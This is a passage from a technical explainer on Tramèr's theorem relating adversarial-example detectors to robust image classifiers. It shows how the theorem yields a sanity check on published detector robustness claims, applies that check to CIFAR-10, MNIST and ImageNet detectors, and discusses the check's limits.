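If $g$ stops at step 1, its answer is $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$ and $f$ accepted it. If step 2 finds an accepted image $x'$, the triangle inequality gives

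$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon,$$

so $f$ must have labelled $x'$ correctly too. Step 3 never happens, because the clean image $x$ is itself within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it. The classifier is therefore right on every image where the original system was robust. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high, because it copies $f$ whenever $f$ gives a label.

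A one-pixel image shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the pixel has the value 100, the true label is "cat" and ε is 8 levels. The system labels values from 98 to 101 "cat", rejects everything else between 92 and 108, and labels 109 "dog". An attacker limited to half of ε, or 4 levels, moves the pixel to 104, which the system rejects. The classifier then searches from 100 to 108, where the only labelled values are 100 and 101, both "cat". If the attacker could move the pixel to 106, the classifier would search from 102 to 110 and find "dog" at 109. The original system would still reject 106, so it withstands larger changes than the classifier does.

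The search is infeasible on real images because even a radius of 4/255 contains far too many images to try. PGD could search faster, but the proof would no longer hold because PGD might miss the accepted image.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits either 00000 or 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, because it takes five to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can also correct up to two flipped bits by choosing the nearest codeword, so 01100 becomes 00000. If three bits of 00000 flip to give 01110, the receiver can still detect the error, but the nearest codeword is now 11111. This code can therefore correct half as many errors as it can detect. In the theorem, the clean image corresponds to the codeword and the altered image to the noisy message.

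### From a classifier to a detector

The converse turns a classifier $g$ that is robust at ε/2 into a system with a detector that is robust at ε. The system labels the input image with $g$, then searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that $g$ labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

Suppose $g$ is robust at ε/2 on a clean image $x$. The system accepts $x$, because no nearby image has a different label. An attacker then moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, up to ε away, and the system accepts that as well. Every image within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ must have the same label as $\hat{x}$, including the image halfway between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of $x$, so its label is correct, and so is the label of $\hat{x}$. (Tramèr states this for any metric, but the proof needs a halfway point. L2 and L∞ provide one, and some other metrics don't.)

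This direction lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the system rejects any clean image that $g$ labels correctly but not robustly. For example, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a system whose robust accuracy with detection is at least 79% at 8/255, but that system would classify only 79% of clean images correctly.

The converse is easier to approximate in practice. One version is Chen and colleagues' CPR, which rejects an image if a short PGD search changes its label. Another uses a classifier with a mathematical proof of robustness and rejects any image for which the proof fails. This may reject more images than necessary, because the proof can fail even when the classifier's prediction for that image is robust.

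*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added a PGD search with a radius of ε/4 to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with it. However, a comparison of attacks later in the paper gives only 45.8% for an adversarially trained model with rejection, so the size of the gain is unclear.

Tramèr also uses the theorem to extend known limits on classifiers to systems with detectors. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can exceed some robust accuracy at ε, no system with a detector and the same clean accuracy can exceed that robust accuracy at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2, but 2ε follows from the theorem.) This argument doesn't extend proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to find, because the theorem's classifier may be slow.

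### Comparing ε with ε/2

A reader can check a published result by comparing the claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε against the best robust accuracy that any classifier has reached at ε/2, on the same dataset, in the same norm and with similar training data. If the paper doesn't report robust accuracy with detection, subtracting the FPR, the share of missed attacks and the clean error from 100% gives a lower bound.

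Tramèr's main example is a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues. Its reported results imply at least 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that figure were right, the slow search above would turn the detector into a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at half the budget, 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 30% robust accuracy at that budget. Either the detector's designers had made a major breakthrough in robust classification that they did not claim, or their attacks were too weak.

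Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one known. Besides detectors described earlier, the CIFAR-10 results cover Miller and colleagues' detector and three others, by Raghuram and colleagues, by Ma and Liu, and by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma:

| Detector | Norm and budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
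|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
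| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Two detectors pass the check. Roth and colleagues' noise test is the only one to pass on CIFAR-10, and Jha and colleagues' detector passes on ImageNet, where its implied classifier scores 30% against a reference of 55%. Tramèr describes the 12 classifiers implied by the other detectors as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but the one implied by Yu and colleagues' detector exceeds the reference by only two points, 7% against 5%.

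The MNIST result for Raghuram and colleagues' detector looks wrong even without the theorem. They reported good detection of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 74%, while the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% at half that budget. A budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore often turn a 3 into a genuine 8 from the dataset, which no detector could distinguish from a clean input.

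Most of the other papers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the papers may not have intended them that way. A paper that claims only to detect certain fixed attacks can fail the check even if its measurements are correct, but a reader can't take those measurements as evidence of robustness to every attack within the budget.

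Stronger attacks had already defeated several of the 12. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's system models how each class generates images, and rejects inputs whose class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the reported robustness of thirteen defences, including this one. They chose it partly because its complexity makes it particularly hard to evaluate. The check avoids this difficulty because it uses only the reported figures.

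### Results that come with a proof

The check assumes that real detectors can handle roughly twice the perturbation budget that real classifiers can. Certified systems are a good test of this assumption because their accuracy is backed by a mathematical proof, so weak attacks can't inflate it.

| Certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) | Certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) |
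|---|---|
| 37% at 8/255 | 39% at 4/255 |
| 32% at 16/255 | 33% at 8/255 |

By the converse theorem, the classifier's 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 implies that a slow detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists. The real detector's robust accuracy is within two percentage points of that, and it is fast enough to use. At double the budget, the gap is one point.

Two pairs of figures are limited evidence, and the match could partly be luck. Tramèr also cautions that the theorem is less informative about certified systems, because extra computation can clearly help with proofs. Given enough time, one could prove that any robust classifier is robust on an image by trying every allowed perturbation. Certified systems also have low accuracy overall (RobustBench lists Zhang and colleagues' classifier with 44.7% clean accuracy), so the same factor may not hold for the much more accurate systems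 that most detection papers describe.

### The check on a 2026 detector

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report enough about their November 2026 verifier for a reader to run the check. The earlier lower bound of 31% for CIFAR-10 used the classifier's accuracy on 2,000 test images. With its 7.0% error on the full test set, and the same FPR and bypass rate, the bound at 8/255 is

$$1 - (7.0\% + 5.6\% + 57.2\%) \approx 30\%.$$

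The theorem then implies a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. Real classifiers had already reached 79% by 2021, so the claim is plausible.

A lower bound can understate a claim, so a result whose bound falls below the reference needs a second check. By the earlier estimate, the verifier's robust accuracy with detection could be as high as about 42%, which is also well below 79%. A bound above the reference needs no second check, because the actual claim can only be higher.

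The check is uninformative for the L2 result because the bound is negative. At a budget of 3.0, 95.6% of successful attacks get past the verifier, and the bound is about −8%.

A plausible result may still be worse than the alternatives. According to RobustBench, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 adversarially trained model keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the full 8/255 without a detector. Its clean accuracy is 87.1%. The verifier's system accepts and correctly labels about the same share of clean images if most of its false alarms fall on correctly labelled images. However, an operator can add the verifier without retraining the classifier.

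### Finding a current reference figure

The 79% dates from 2021, and classifiers have improved since. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% at 8/255. RobustBench doesn't list the model's accuracy at 4/255, but it must lie between those two figures.

An evaluator can use the 2021 classifiers to narrow this down roughly. One from the paper that Tramèr relied on has 88.5% clean accuracy and 64.2% accuracy at 8/255. If it is close to the model that Tramèr measured, the 79% he found at 4/255 is about three fifths of the way from 64.2% to 88.5%. The same proportion would put the 2026 leader at about 86%. Tramèr used only one of AutoAttack's attacks, so both the 79% and the 86% may be a little high. For a better number, the evaluator can run AutoAttack at half the budget on a leading classifier with public weights.

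A detector claiming 82% at 8/255 would have failed the check in 2021 but might pass it now. However, the 2026 leader was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The theorem's classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so the fairest comparison is with classifiers trained on similar data. It would still be surprising if a detector trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs reached 82%.

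Leaderboards are also less useful when ε/2 is far from their standard budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) measures robust accuracy over a range of budgets and reports pairs of defences whose ranking reverses as the budget grows, including a pair of CIFAR-10 models under L2 attacks. RobustBench ranks L2 models at a budget of 0.5, but the check on Miller and colleagues' detector needs the best classifier at 1.45, which may be a different model. Such reversals seem rarer under L∞ attacks, where the paper reports only one, on ImageNet.

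### What the check can miss

Roth and colleagues' noise test passed the check, with 66% against 79%, but the detector-aware attacks described earlier still reduced its detection rate to zero. Failing the check can give a reader reason to doubt a result, but passing it is no evidence that the attacks in the paper were strong enough.

Palumbo and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion from passing this check. Their full system, TLDR, reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They call 79% a theoretical upper bound and treat staying below it as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. But 79% was the best known result in 2021, and Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out a better classifier. His proof also concerns a fixed system, whereas TLDR changes because it also trains on the unlabelled test images, which an attacker may already have altered, before it labels or rejects them. It's therefore not obvious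 that the comparison applies.

A result that passes this check can still overstate how well a defense works. TLDR's score of 85.3% under the weakest attack tested would have failed the check. Its 75.6% under AutoAttack would have passed, but an attack designed for TLDR lowered the score further.

One analysis makes better use of the theorem, as a tool for designing defenses. If some classifier can withstand perturbations of size 2ε on every image, then a defense that trains on the test images and rejects none of them can handle attacks up to ε. Adding Tramèr's method of rejecting images near a decision boundary extends this to 3ε. The guarantee holds only if the defense finds a classifier that meets the guarantee's conditions, which it may not.

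The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, which are stickers that change one region of an image as much as the attacker likes. People usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure violates the triangle inequality. A small patch in the top left corner may turn $x$ into $\hat{x}$, and another in the bottom right may turn $\hat{x}$ into $x'$, but a single patch that turns $x$ into $x'$ would have to cover almost the whole image. Step 2 of the construction could therefore find an accepted image that is much too far from the original for the detector's robustness to apply.

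### Could extra computation explain a high figure?

If a detector fails the check, its claimed result implies that a very accurate but very slow classifier exists. The result might still be correct if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones.

Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, mainly because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. A proof for one artificial task shows that greater robustness requires more data, regardless of the computing power available. The theorem's classifier also can't use unlimited computation to train a better model, because it takes the detector as it is and does all its extra computation when an image arrives.

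Later results complicate the argument about data. Among CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench counts as using no extra data, the best accuracy at 8/255 rose from 66.1% in 2021 to 73.7% in 2024. The 2021 model trained on 100 million synthetic images and the 2024 model on 300 million. More computation during training therefore seems to improve robustness somewhat, though the gain is small next to the 45-point gap between Miller and colleagues' claim and the best classifier.

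Theoretical and experimental results differ on the value of computation after training. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that, for a generative task they built from cryptographic tools, a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed model. One question in such a task can have several valid answers, so two models can disagree without either being wrong. In classification, a disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, and their proof about classifiers depends on this. They leave open whether a classification task could behave like their generative one.

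Gluch and colleagues also explain that Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply in their setting, where the attacker may submit any input and everyone has limited computing power. They cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce, Gowal and colleagues of image defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attacks, none of the defences tested was more robust than a fixed model, and all were slower.

The theorem therefore can't rule out a detector that does much better than the check allows. Tramèr advises anyone who believes they have such a detector to also openly claim the breakthrough in robust classification, and to expect the scrutiny that claim would receive.
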